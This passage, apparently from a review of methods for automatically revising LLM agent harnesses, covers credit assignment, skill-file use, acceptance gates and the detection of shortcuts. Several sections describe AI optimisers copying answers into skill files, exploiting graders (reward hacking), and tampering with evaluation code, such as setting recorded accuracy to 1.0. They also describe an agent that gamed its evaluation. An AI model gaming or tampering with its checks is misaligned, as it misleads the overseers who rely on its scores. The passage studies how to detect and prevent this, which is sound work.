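Gains can fail to add up even when the edits do not conflict. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided a small model's instructions into four sections: role, strategy, format and control. The control section holds rules such as not repeating an action that had no effect. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, revising only the control section raised the success rate by 11.9 points, while revising any other section alone made no clear difference. The four separate gains added up to 16.4 points, but revising all four sections in one process raised the success rate by only 1.5 points.

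Nguyen and colleagues gave the joint process 64 practice attempts, or 16 per section, which is too few for their optimiser to test and accept even one edit. All four sections therefore stayed empty, and the "revised" harness was identical to the original. Its 1.5-point lead, about two tasks, can only have been chance. The comparison doesn't show how the four improved sections would have worked together, because no run combined them. A test of interactions has to combine the same finished edits that were tested separately.

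In other systems the parts work well together. *Asclepius* (2026) describes an agent for clinical tasks that has a self-revising harness, skills and helper agents. The full combination did better than any one part alone on timeliness and critical actions. The self-revising harness was the strongest single part across all batches of cases, but on the held-out batches it barely beat the baseline, and the helper agents did best. The credit a part deserves can therefore depend on which tasks it is measured on.

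### Edits the agent never uses

The model receives a standing prompt on every task, but it usually has to choose to open a skill file. If it doesn't open the file, even a good edit to it will have no effect, and a developer who looks only at the score may conclude that the advice was bad.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than Agentic Harness Engineering, measured separately how well models write useful edits and how much they benefit from edits. It used SWE-bench Verified for fixing software bugs, MCP-Atlas for using online tools, and SkillsBench for mixed practical tasks. To compare optimisers, the researchers had seven models revise harnesses for the same three working models and averaged the gains. To compare working models, they paired six with the same three optimisers and took each working model's best gain. The agent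 attempted every task before the optimiser could learn from it, so no edit could contain the answer to the task being scored.

The choice of optimiser made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst optimisers differed by at most 3.1 points, and no model was best on all three. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest average gain on SkillsBench. For one task about counting events in a data stream, it and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills with the same five steps, and the same agent solved the task with either skill.

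Lin, Wu and colleagues therefore advise developers to spend money on a better working model before a better optimiser. Their results support this for absolute scores. The gains from optimisers were small, but on MCP-Atlas they ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 points, so the best optimiser helped six times as much as the worst. The study also kept the revision method fixed. Deng and colleagues' results with DeFA suggest that a better way of diagnosing failures can help even if a larger model using the old method does not.

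The working models differed much more. The table gives each one's best gain in percentage points. For SkillsBench, it also shows how often the agent loaded at least one skill and how often it followed a skill once loaded.

| Working model | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on MCP-Atlas | Gain on SkillsBench | Loaded a skill | Followed it once loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 25% | 14% |
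| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 96% | 76% |

On the first two benchmarks, moderately capable models gained the most. The strongest models had less room to improve because they already solved many of the tasks with the seed harness. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, but it loaded a skill in only a quarter of its runs and followed it in a seventh of those, or fewer than 4% of all runs. Opus 4.6 loaded and followed a skill in 72% of its runs.

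Weak models also follow a skill less closely as a run goes on. Another model scored how closely agents followed their skills at different stages, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the final check, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

In one failure, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer message with its plan. The harness accepts such requests only on their own, so it rejected the message. In another failure, the model loaded a skill for turning essays into an audiobook. The skill listed several speech programs to try in turn, but the first step failed because of a missing file. The model never tried the alternatives and eventually declared the task complete without a valid recording. Better advice would not have helped in either case. A simple change to the control code, to accept loading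 requests inside longer messages, might fix the first failure.

These measurements, from SkillsBench, don't fully explain the pattern of gains. Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus 4.6, and Qwen3-235B gained least even though it loaded skills almost every time. The measurements do show that an agent can fail to load a skill, or load it and fail to follow it, so a developer should log both loading and following. If the agent never opened the edited skill on a task, a change in that task's result must have another cause. Comparing the tasks where it opened the skill with the rest is less informative, because the agent chooses when to open it, and those tasks may be harder or easier than average.

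### Whether optimisers know what to fix first

*Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) tests whether an optimiser can tell in advance which part of a harness most needs work. For each of 182 harnesses, three coding agents wrote new versions, each aimed at the prompt, tools, memory or workflow. The researchers ran these versions and ranked the four parts by how much changing them improved the agent's success rate. They kept only harnesses for which the three coding agents' results broadly agreed. The optimisers under test then had to reproduce the ranking from the harness and its history, without running anything.

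The twelve optimisers picked the right part first in 22% to 31% of cases. Random guessing would average 25%, and over 182 cases it would often miss that figure by three points or more, so most of the twelve did no better than guessing. Still, optimisers with higher accuracy tended to produce larger improvements when they revised a harness over ten rounds. The correlation was 0.602 ($p = 0.038$), but with only twelve optimisers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87. The relationship also did not hold on the text-to-SQL tasks. Ranking ability may well matter, but this is weak evidence for choosing one optimiser over another.

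In the same study, human reviewers judged that 45% to 48% of the updates optimisers made in real revision runs were harmful. Of the harmful changes outside the prompt, 94.4% survived into the final harness. When three models compared harnesses from before and after their own updates, they correctly judged whether the update had helped in 33% to 55% of cases, which is close to chance. The test was small, with forty pairs per model, but the result fits the poor regression forecasts in Agentic Harness Engineering.

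Much of the difficulty in repairing a harness lies in finding the fault. Three optimisers were given 100 harnesses with known flaws and repaired between 5% and 18% of them. When the researchers named the faulty part, the same optimisers repaired between 35% and 56%. A separate step that tests which part is responsible could therefore be worth adding.

### Dividing credit by formula

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among its parts. It is a part's average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. In the SQL example, the retry rule contributes +4 if added first and −3 if added second, an average of +0.5. The data check contributes +3 or −4, an average of −0.5. The two values add up to the pair's total effect of zero, but they make both edits look almost irrelevant, even though either would be worth keeping without the other.

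*AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests automatic credit assignment on an agent that manages a portfolio of ten stocks. The agent learns which of several ways of retrieving memories works best, and periodically writes an explanation of recent losses to guide its next decisions. The paper measures results by the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return by its volatility.

| How the system assigned credit | Sharpe ratio |
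|---|---|
| Gave the whole result to the choice in use | 2.13 |
| Asked a language model to divide the credit | 1.49 |
| Combined Shapley values with estimates of what would have happened otherwise | 1.04 |

The simplest rule did best, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate methods add their own errors when the data is this noisy. The standard version of AEL also has few components to assign credit among, because it adjusts only how the agent retrieves memories and keeps the tools and planner fixed. A simple rule might do worse in a system that edits everything at once. The final test covered only 28 trading periods, and even AEL's lead over a version without the written explanations could be due to chance ($p = 0.38$).

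Making more of the harness adjustable also lowered the score. The Sharpe ratio fell to 0.43 when the system also learned which tools to use for each stock, and to 0.41 when it could rewrite its planner. Xu and colleagues blame a shortage of data, because the system had to judge 120 combinations of twelve tools and ten stocks from 208 trading periods in total.

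## Detecting memorised answers and task-specific rules

An edit can raise the score by itself and still be worthless, because it may work only on the tasks the optimiser has read. Tests of credit assignment don't detect this. Suppose the optimiser copies an answer into the skill file and predicts that this will fix one question. The prediction comes true, and the question fails again if a developer deletes the line, so the edit passes those tests.

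### From copied answers to exploiting the grader

Shortcuts range from blatant to subtle. After practice on the racing database, the SQL agent's skill file could contain any of these invented lines:

| Shortcut | Invented line in the skill file | Why the practice score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Copied answer | "For 'Which driver scored the most points in 2009?', submit `SELECT 'Jenson', 'Button'`" | The query returns the right row without reading the data |
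| Many worked examples from training tasks | "Example 31: 'How many races were held in 2009?' `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM races WHERE year = 2009`" | Most practice questions now have a close match in the file |
| Rule that fits a quirk of the dataset | "If a question names no season, use 2009" | Most of the practice questions happen to be about 2009 |
| Exploit of the grader | "If unsure between two drivers, return both" | A careless grader checks only that the right row is present |

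The copied answer does not help with any other question. Worked examples are harder to judge, because a few good ones can show the model how to write a certain kind of query. The last two lines contain no answers, and the rule about 2009 could be mistaken for ordinary advice.

An optimiser can also put a shortcut into the control code. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *HarnessX* that the optimiser could add a step that rewrites the agent's output to match what the grader expects. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how the grader measures success.

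Some shortcuts work across a whole benchmark, so testing on new questions from the same benchmark catches copied answers but not these shortcuts. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In the text version of these documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in millions of dollars", come immediately before a table, and more than half of the questions mention such a unit. An optimiser could therefore write a rule to look for the unit just above the table. The rule would also work on new OfficeQA questions, because they use the same documents, but it could fail if another program converted the documents to text and put the units elsewhere.

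### Why revision favours shortcuts

Suppose an agent failed four practice questions because it took drivers' points from the team table. A note about which table to use might have a 70% chance of fixing each one, or 2.8 of the four on average. Copying the four answers into the skill file would fix all four. On four new questions of the same kind, the note would still fix 2.8 on average, but the copied answers would fix none. A system that compares edits only on the practice questions will choose the copied answers.

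Copying an answer also requires no diagnosis, whereas a general rule helps only if the optimiser has correctly identified what went wrong. Even good methods often miss the faulty step. An optimiser can copy answers without intending to cheat, because if its task is to fix failures and it is given each failed question next to the correct answer, writing that answer down is the simplest fix.

Diagnosis from known answers makes memorisation easier. In HarnessEvolve, the optimiser reads reference trajectories from runs in which the agent already had the answer. For the SQL agent, such a run ends with a complete, correct query, so hiding the answer key from the optimiser would achieve little if it could still read these runs. Runs that succeed without the answer, such as those RiseHarness uses, also contain correct answers, but only to tasks the agent can sometimes solve.

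An optimiser that reads only failed runs can't copy correct answers from them, although it may know or work out some. But HarnessEvolve did far worse without its reference runs, so Jiang and colleagues let the optimiser see the answers, and its edits are checked afterwards.

### HarnessEvolve's quality gate

A quality gate checks the content of an edit before the system spends any runs on testing it. In HarnessEvolve, Jiang and colleagues give this job to a separate model, so that the optimiser doesn't judge its own work. The gate examines every file that the optimiser has changed, in two ways:

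- **Leakage:** the model compares the edit with the failed questions and their correct answers, and scores from 0 to 1 how directly the edit copies them. A score above 0.8 means rejection.
- **Bloat:** the model counts the worked examples that the edit adds. More than five in one file means rejection.

One failing file blocks the whole update. The optimiser then receives a written reason and can revise the update up to three times. If the last revision still fails, the system drops the update and moves on to the next batch of tasks.

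The gate has to come before the performance test because that test reruns practice questions, and an edit that contains their answers would probably pass easily.

To measure the gate's effect, Jiang and colleagues removed it and revised the harness again. Accuracy on CloudCoreNetwork-QA fell from 86.9% to 80.1%. The gate added 6.8 points, much less than the reference trajectories or the grouping of failures did. HarnessEvolve still beat every rival method without the gate.

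The version without the gate still used validation tasks to choose its final harness. Those tasks should have favoured harnesses with fewer copied answers, so the 6.8-point loss suggests that filtering shortcuts out earlier also helps. One possible reason is that an accepted edit becomes the starting point for later ones. But the experiment removed both checks together, so it doesn't show whether leakage or bloat caused the loss. It also doesn't show how many of the rejected edits contained shortcuts.

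### What a check of the text can miss

The gate would almost certainly reject the invented line that returns Jenson Button. It would probably accept the rule about 2009 and the advice to return both drivers, because neither quotes a question or an answer. Such a narrow rule can fit the practice questions as closely as a list of answers does.

Worked examples can also accumulate, because the limit applies only to the new examples in each update. If an optimiser adds five to the same file in each of ten accepted updates, the file ends up with fifty. A limit on the total number in the file would prevent this.

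A hint can reveal an answer without stating it. For example, the optimiser might write that the 2009 Formula One champion drove for Brawn and was not Rubens Barrichello. Brawn had only two drivers that year, so the answer must be Jenson Button. Whether the gate catches this hint depends on the judging model, and a score of 0.7 would let it through.

Fixed rules are more predictable than a model's judgement. HarnessCompass, another system for revising harnesses, tells its optimiser to propose only rules that could apply to new tasks. When Zhu and colleagues adapted it to OfficeQA, they also wrote a program to scan each edit before any test runs. It rejected edits that:

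- shared eight consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) with a practice question
- named a file containing an answer
- paired a year from a question with a long number from its answer.

These rules detect copied text with little compute and give the same result every time, but they miss paraphrases. Excluding copied text also doesn't make the remaining edits useful. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the harness from HarnessCompass scored 64.0% on OfficeQA, compared with 68.0% for the seed harness.

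### Keeping the grader out of reach

Restricting the optimiser's write access can prevent some shortcuts. Agentic Harness Engineering (Lin et al.) lets the optimiser write only to the folder that holds the harness. The grader, the run records, the software that logs them and the model's settings are read-only. The optimiser therefore can't disable the grader, switch to another model or give the model a larger reasoning budget. A better model or a larger budget might produce better answers, but the gain would not come from the harness.

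*Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, gives the optimiser much wider access. The optimiser can read the expected answers and use a command line and the web, which the benchmark's designers consider necessary for diagnosing failures. They separate the optimiser from the test runs instead. Each run gets a frozen copy of the harness, an empty workspace and a version of the task without the answer. The agent cannot open the optimiser's notes or files from other runs.

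This separation doesn't stop the optimiser from writing an answer into a skill file, because the file is part of the frozen harness. A developer still needs to check the edits, or test the harness on tasks whose answers the optimiser has never seen.

The agent might also find an answer during a run. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes two safeguards. The answers and grading tests enter the environment only after the agent has finished, and every task description forbids taking answers from published solutions or evaluation files. The second safeguard is weaker because an agent can ignore an instruction, but developers can't remove published solutions from the web.

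Even a grader that nobody can edit may have weaknesses. HarnessX gives an example from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and file reading. In the tenth round of revision, an edit to a tool, the prompt and some settings raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%, a net gain of about five of the 103 tasks. The edit had passed both a review by a model whose job includes catching reward hacking and a check that the agent could still solve the tasks it had solved before.

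In the next round, the trajectories showed that the edit had improved retrieval on most of the newly solved tasks. On the others, the agent had passed by exploiting regularities in the format the grader accepted, without retrieving the information. The score alone could not have revealed this. Two rounds after the edit, the system restricted the tool to tasks where a second search could confirm its output, which kept the real improvement that undoing the edit would have lost. *HarnessX* reports its gains only on the tasks used for revision, so some of the gains may come from other shortcuts that nobody has found.

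Detailed feedback from the grader can also help an optimiser memorise answers, because raw errors can reveal what a hidden test expects. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) revises harnesses for agents that write secure code. It hides from the agent the attack that the grader will try on its code, but gives the optimiser overall scores and samples of what happened in earlier runs. A stricter developer could show the optimiser only a pass or fail, but this would remove details that help with diagnosis. Self-Harness, for instance, uses the grader's reason for a failure to group similar cases.

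### How often edits tamper with the evaluation

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) searches the published records of five systems for harness tampering, which it defines broadly as edits that create the appearance of progress or break rules about how the system runs, scores, selects and records new versions. In one example, most of a large change is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

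They first tested how well models can spot such edits. GPT 5.6 Sol inserted pairs of edits into real records of harness changes. In each pair, one edit tampered with the system and the other was harmless, but both were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor couldn't tell them apart by their style.

GPT 5.6 Luna judged 89.6% of the edits correctly when told which lines to examine. Claude Opus 5 judged 90.4% correctly but cost about 33 times as much. When Luna had to search a whole change for tampering without being told where to look, it found 74.9% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless cases.

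Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit the real runs. It flagged at least one problem in the following share of revision rounds:

| System | Rounds flagged |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

These figures probably include many false alarms. A round can contain many edits, and if Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each of ten harmless edits, it would flag at least one 48% of the time ($1 - 0.937^{10}$). The broad definition also covers poor record-keeping, such as linking a result to the wrong version of the agent. The audit is therefore better evidence that tampering occurs in real runs than of how common it is. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had also gamed its evaluation.

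Wang and colleagues found that flagged edits often persisted among the ancestors of a system's best agent. A single missed shortcut can therefore affect many later versions. This is a reason to check edits when the optimiser makes them, as well as inspecting the final harness.

### Telling useful knowledge from a shortcut

A strict filter can also reject good edits. An agent that works with the racing database should learn to take drivers' points from `results`, even though that advice is useless for a hospital database. A filter that rejected every rule mentioning a particular table would remove some of the most valuable lessons.

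Zhu and colleagues distinguish useful knowledge from shortcuts by what a rule relies on. A rule captures useful knowledge if it relies on things the task requires, such as the content of the documents or what a tool does. It is a shortcut if it relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in this version of the benchmark, such as a file name or the order of search results. In a multiple-choice test, for example, learning to write answers in a form the grader can read, such as "Answer: C", is useful. Learning to prefer C because it is often the right answer is a shortcut. Shuffling the options exposes this shortcut.

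Their general test is to change such a feature, keep the questions, answers and scoring the same, and measure how much of the harness's gain disappears:

$$\Delta = [R(c) - R(c_0)] - [R'(c) - R'(c_0)]$$

Here $R$ is the success rate on the original benchmark, $R'$ is the success rate after the change, $c$ is the revised harness and $c_0$ is the seed harness. The test compares gains because the change may also make the tasks harder for the seed harness. If both harnesses lose ten points, $\Delta$ is zero.

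Zhu and colleagues automated this test in a system called CHASE. After one model revises the harness, a second model looks for a change to the benchmark's format that would make the revision's gain disappear. A program checks that the questions, answers, available information and scoring stay the same. If the gain also shrinks on fresh tasks, the system saves the format change and uses it to test later harnesses. Each later harness may lose at most five points of its gain under that change.

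To measure shortcuts directly, the researchers built Syn-Ledger, a set of invented accounting tasks with planted shortcuts. They tested each harness on 208 tasks, first with the shortcuts and then without them.

| Harness | Score with shortcuts | Gain over seed | Score without shortcuts | Gain over seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 81.9% | | 15.2% | |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | +11.7 | 18.3% | +3.0 |
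| CHASE | 87.2% | +5.3 | 38.3% | +23.1 |

The seed's score fell sharply without the planted shortcuts, so the agent was already relying on them before any revision. HarnessEvolve had the highest score with the shortcuts in place, but most of its gain disappeared when they were removed. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gain runs from −1.4 to 7.7 points, so there may have been no real improvement. HarnessEvolve's quality gate was active throughout, which fits the concern that checking for copied answers misses subtler shortcuts.

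This was a harsh test for HarnessEvolve because Zhu and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves and ran a reduced version of the method, with three passes through the training tasks where the original allows up to twenty. Results on existing benchmarks were less clear. On 21 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with five attempts at each, changing the layout of the task descriptions and tool outputs reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points, or from nine extra successes to four in 105 attempts. On OfficeQA, its small gain rose from 1.3 to 2.6 points after the change in format.

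A rule can lose its gain without being a shortcut. In CHASE's first round on OfficeQA, the revised harness sensibly told the agent to keep an explicit unit for every number in a calculation. It beat the seed harness by 8.2 points on the questions used for revision, but did 5.1 points worse than the seed when the search tool returned the same text in a different format. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the agent had come to rely on the usual position of the units. In such cases, making the advice more robust may be better than deleting it.

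A developer could test the SQL agent in a similar way. Suppose the skill file contains the rule "use the first table listed that has a points column". Shuffling the order in which the lookup tool lists tables would expose the rule as a shortcut, while the advice to use `results` would still work.

To detect a copied answer, the developer could change the drivers' points in a copy of the database so that someone else wins in 2009, then recompute the correct answer. An agent that relies on the copied answer will still return Jenson Button, while one that has learned where to find the points will name the new winner. Shuffling the tables would not expose a copied answer, because the correct answer stays the same.

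Renaming the tables would also break the advice about `results`. That is a fault in the advice only if the agent has to work with databases it has never seen. In that case, the developer should rename the tables and expect the agent to find the right one by reading the schema. If the agent will only ever use this database, it needs to know the table names, and the test should keep them.

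## Deciding whether to accept an edit

An edit can pass every check of its text and still make the agent worse, so most systems also run the agent with the edit and compare scores. A performance gate is a rule that accepts or rejects an edit based on its measured effect. The main difficulty is that an agent's score varies from run to run. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity*, reran an unchanged harness on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and its score changed by about nine points, which is more than the effect of many edits.

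### Four acceptance rules

Let $A(c, B)$ be the share of tasks in batch $B$ that the agent solves with harness $c$. HarnessEvolve replaces the current harness $c$ with a candidate $c'$ only if both of these conditions hold:

$$A(c', B_j) - A(c, B_j) \ge \delta$$

$$A(c, B_l) - A(c', B_l) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for each of the } R \text{ latest earlier batches } B_l$$

$B_j$ is the batch whose failures the optimiser has just studied. The candidate must gain at least $\delta$ on it and lose at most $\epsilon$ on each earlier batch. Jiang and colleagues use batches of 40 tasks with $\delta = 0$, $\epsilon = 0.025$ and $R = 2$, so a candidate can pass with no gain on the current batch and a loss of one task on each of the two earlier batches. An accepted candidate immediately becomes the working harness.

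Self-Harness uses two fixed sets of tasks. The optimiser learns from failures on the first set and never sees the second, which serves only to test edits. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the number of successful attempts on the two sets, the system accepts a candidate when:

$$\Delta_1 \ge 0, \quad \Delta_2 \ge 0, \quad \max(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) > 0$$

The agent attempts each task twice. A candidate edit that gains ten successes on one set but loses one on the other is rejected, even though the total has risen.

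In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues test several candidate edits per round, each on its own, and merge the compatible ones that pass. They don't run the merged harness through the gate before using it as the starting point for the next round. This is risky because Self-Harness could accept and merge two edits that clash, like the retry rule and the data check in the earlier SQL example.

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, revise a single skill file and test each new version on a selection set $V$, separate from the tasks the optimiser reads:

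$$A(c', V) > A(c, V)$$

An edit that only ties the existing score is rejected. The optimiser makes only a few changes per step, four by default at the start of a run. It also receives a list of recently rejected edits and the drop in score that followed each, so that it doesn't propose them again.

Agentic Harness Engineering, by Lin and colleagues, needs no separate test runs because it adopts edits first and reverts them if the predicted fixes do not appear in the next round. But a harmful edit stays in place for at least a round, and the optimiser then bases its next diagnosis partly on runs that the edit has affected. A useless edit can also survive by chance. If one correct prediction were enough to keep an edit, a useless edit with four predicted fixes would survive about 24% of the time ($1 - 0.935^4$), given the 6.5% success rate of random predictions.

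How a method treats ties and small losses can determine whether it accepts an edit. Suppose the SQL agent solves 32 of 40 questions both before and after an edit, but solves one fewer question from an earlier batch after the edit. HarnessEvolve would accept the edit. SkillOpt would reject it because of the tie, and Self-Harness would reject it if the lost question belonged to either of its sets.

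### How often chance decides

HarnessEvolve's settings allow a rough estimate of how much luck affects the comparison between two harnesses. Assume that the agent solves each task independently with probability 0.8 under either harness, and that the system runs both harnesses afresh, once per task. The number of tasks solved in a batch of 40 then has a variance of $40 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 6.4$. The difference between the two harnesses' totals has twice that variance, 12.8, so its standard deviation is 3.58 tasks, or almost nine percentage points.

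Take an edit that does nothing. Let $D$ be the candidate's number of solved tasks minus the current harness's. The edit needs $D \ge 0$ on the current batch and $D \ge -1$ on each earlier one. The normal approximation, with the usual half-task correction for whole numbers, gives:

$$P(D \ge 0) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{3.58}\right) \approx 0.556$$

$$P(D \ge -1) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{1.5}{3.58}\right) \approx 0.663$$

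$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The edit has to pass on all three batches, so its overall chance of passing is $0.556 \times 0.663^2 \approx 0.24$.

If an edit raises the true success rate from 80% to 85%, the difference in tasks solved averages two, with a standard deviation of 3.39. The edit has a 0.770 probability of passing on the current batch and 0.849 on each earlier one, which gives it a 55% chance of being accepted. For an edit that lowers the rate to 75%, these probabilities are 0.344 and 0.447, and the chance of acceptance is 7%.

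The gate therefore rejects most harmful edits, but it also rejects nearly half of the helpful ones and accepts a quarter of those that have no effect. The share of accepted edits that help depends heavily on the mix of proposals. Suppose that out of 100 edits, 20 help by five points, 20 hurt by five points and 60 have no effect. The gate would accept about 11 helpful edits, 15 with no effect and one or two harmful ones, so most of the accepted edits would not help.

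The calculation assumes that an edit has the same effect on every batch. But the optimiser wrote the edit after reading failures from the current batch, so the edit may work better there than elsewhere. If it does, the first condition is easier to meet than calculated.

Self-Harness is about equally exposed to luck. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues used 67 tasks for diagnosis and 33 for the second set. If the agent solves half of them on average, which is close to the rate for two of their three models, a useless edit passes about 28% of the time, one that raises the true success rate by five points 60%, and one that lowers it by five points 7%. All candidates in a round are also compared with the same evaluation of the current harness, so several useless edits can pass together if that evaluation happens to go badly. The final harness for GLM-5 raised the success rate on the second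 set only from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra success in 66 attempts.

SkillOpt's rule makes only one comparison. Yang and colleagues used 140 selection tasks for ALFWorld, the household simulation. If the current and edited skills were both run afresh on those tasks and the agent solved 80% of them, a useless edit would pass 47% of the time. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares five methods of revising skills, describes its version of SkillOpt as running both skills on the same cases.

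If the system instead keeps the current version's old score, later candidates have to beat a score that tends to be lucky. If every proposed edit does nothing, a candidate passes only by setting a new record, and the $k$-th version tested, counting the original as the first, has about a $1/k$ chance of doing so. Twenty useless edits would then produce about 2.6 acceptances on average ($1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/21$).

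This matters because SkillOpt accepted only one to four edits per run, and Yang and colleagues treat the small number as direct evidence that the gate works, but chance alone could produce a similar number. The gains on separate test tasks are better evidence that the accepted edits helped, although the size of the gains is uncertain. Yang and colleagues credit a single accepted edit with a gain of 29.3 points on a mathematics benchmark, but they compare against an agent with no skill file, whereas the run started with a short one. Their cost figures for the run imply a gain of only about six points.

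### More attempts, paired tasks and larger batches

The table shows how changes to HarnessEvolve's test would affect the chance that an edit passes. It uses the same approximation as before.

| Test | Edit that does nothing | True 5-point gain | True 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessEvolve's settings | 24% | 55% | 7% |
| Same, but a tie on the current batch fails | 20% | 48% | 5% |
| Four attempts per task, or batches of 160 | 29% | 84% | 2% |
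| Four attempts per task, and a gain of at least 2.5 points on the current batch | 17% | 70% | under 1% |
| HarnessEvolve's settings, with tasks of mixed difficulty | 36% | 82% | 4% |

Four attempts per task make the gate much better at distinguishing useful edits from harmful ones. In this simple model, larger batches have the same effect, since 160 attempts give the same information however they are divided among tasks. In practice, 160 different tasks are better than 40 tasks repeated four times, because they cover more of the situations the agent may face. But larger batches mean fewer revisions for each pass through the training tasks.

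More attempts raise a useless edit's chance of passing from 24% to 29%. With unlimited attempts, the chance would approach 50%, because the earlier batches would almost never show a false loss of more than one task, while the result on the current batch would still be equally likely to fall just above or just below zero. Only a margin above zero keeps useless edits out, but without extra attempts, a margin also rejects more of the useful ones. Accepting a useless edit makes the harness longer and gives later edits more to conflict with.

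The last row of the table is closer to real benchmarks, where an agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Its hypothetical batch has 28 tasks that the agent always solves, four that it never solves and eight that it solves half the time. The average is still 80%, but only the results on those last eight tasks can change by chance, so the standard deviation of the difference falls from 3.58 tasks to 2. In this row, the useful edit fixes two of the never-solved tasks in each batch, and the harmful edit breaks two of the always-solved ones.

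This reduction in noise depends on a paired comparison, in which both harnesses attempt the same tasks, as they do in HarnessEvolve. If each harness had its own random sample, one might get more easy tasks than the other, and the standard deviation would return to about 3.58. Pairing had no effect in the first calculation because all tasks were equally hard.

To accept a true five-point gain 80% of the time and a useless edit only 5% of the time, a single comparison would need this many attempts per harness:

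$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, (0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 710$$

The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% targets. With tasks of mixed difficulty, the same formula gives about 250 tasks. Both figures are far above the 40 tasks in HarnessEvolve's current batch.

### Leaving the measurement to ordinary code

Luo and colleagues separate proposing edits from judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the failures, suggests a cause and writes three or four candidate edits per round. Ordinary scripts choose the tasks, count the successes and run the statistical tests. The model starts these scripts but doesn't calculate scores itself, because language models make arithmetic mistakes and a script gives the same answer every time.

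Each candidate first attempts 15 to 30 tasks, once each, and is rejected only if it does much worse than the original harness. The remaining candidates attempt the full training set three times and must pass three checks.

The first check is whether the measurement is valid. If a sandbox crashes or a grader times out, the system repeats the attempt up to twice before scoring it as zero. Luo and colleagues give an example in which counting crashes as failures reverses the ranking of two harnesses. Harness X solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while harness Y solves each 40% of the time, so X averages 50% and Y averages 40%. But if the first task's environment crashes in 80% of attempts and the system counts those crashes as failures, X scores 14% and Y scores 24%.

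The second check is whether the edit did anything. Each edit leaves a mark in the log when it takes effect, and the system gives it no credit for attempts without that mark. Luo and colleagues tried ten edits on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A rule that accepted any edit with a higher average score would have credited four of them, but one of the four, a method for shortening the agent's context, had never been triggered. This check takes little effort and could be added to any of the systems above, although it is harder to apply to a line in a prompt, which the model reads every time but may ignore.

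The third check is a significance test. For each task $i$, the system calculates $d_i$, the difference between the two harnesses' success rates over three attempts. It then divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of tasks. Luo and colleagues credit a gain only if $z$ is at least 1.96, which an edit with no effect would reach about 2.5% of the time.

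The test can reject large apparent gains when there are few tasks. On SWE-bench, the chosen harness gained 13.9 points on 101 training tasks and 5.1 points on 26 test tasks. The gain on the test tasks had $z = 0.78$, so Luo and colleagues did not count it as an improvement. On Terminal-Bench, a gain of 6.3 points on 53 training tasks also failed, with $z = 1.60$, but the same harness passed on the test tasks with a gain of 9.3 points and $z = 2.71$.

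Luo and colleagues apply the stricter 1.96 threshold only to the gains they report. During the search, a candidate can become the basis for the next round if its average over three attempts beats the original harness. Useless edits can therefore still accumulate during the search, but the final claim rests on a single comparison on tasks not used in the search.

They also estimate that about 60% of the time, a gate based on one attempt per task would credit an edit that does nothing, and that 25% of the time the apparent gain would be at least three points. The 60% figure is close to the 56% calculated above for HarnessEvolve's current batch, before the earlier batches remove some of these edits.

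The significance test treats the tasks as independent, so it doesn't account for anything that shifts many results at once, such as an overloaded server. Such a shift may explain the nine-point change on AppWorld. The credited gain there was 15.5 points, well above the drift, but its $z$ of 6.44 probably overstates the certainty. Alternating attempts with the old and new harness would help, because a slow server would then affect both. A harness that exploits a weak grader can also pass the test, as Luo and colleagues point out.

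### Confidence bounds and tests that can stop early

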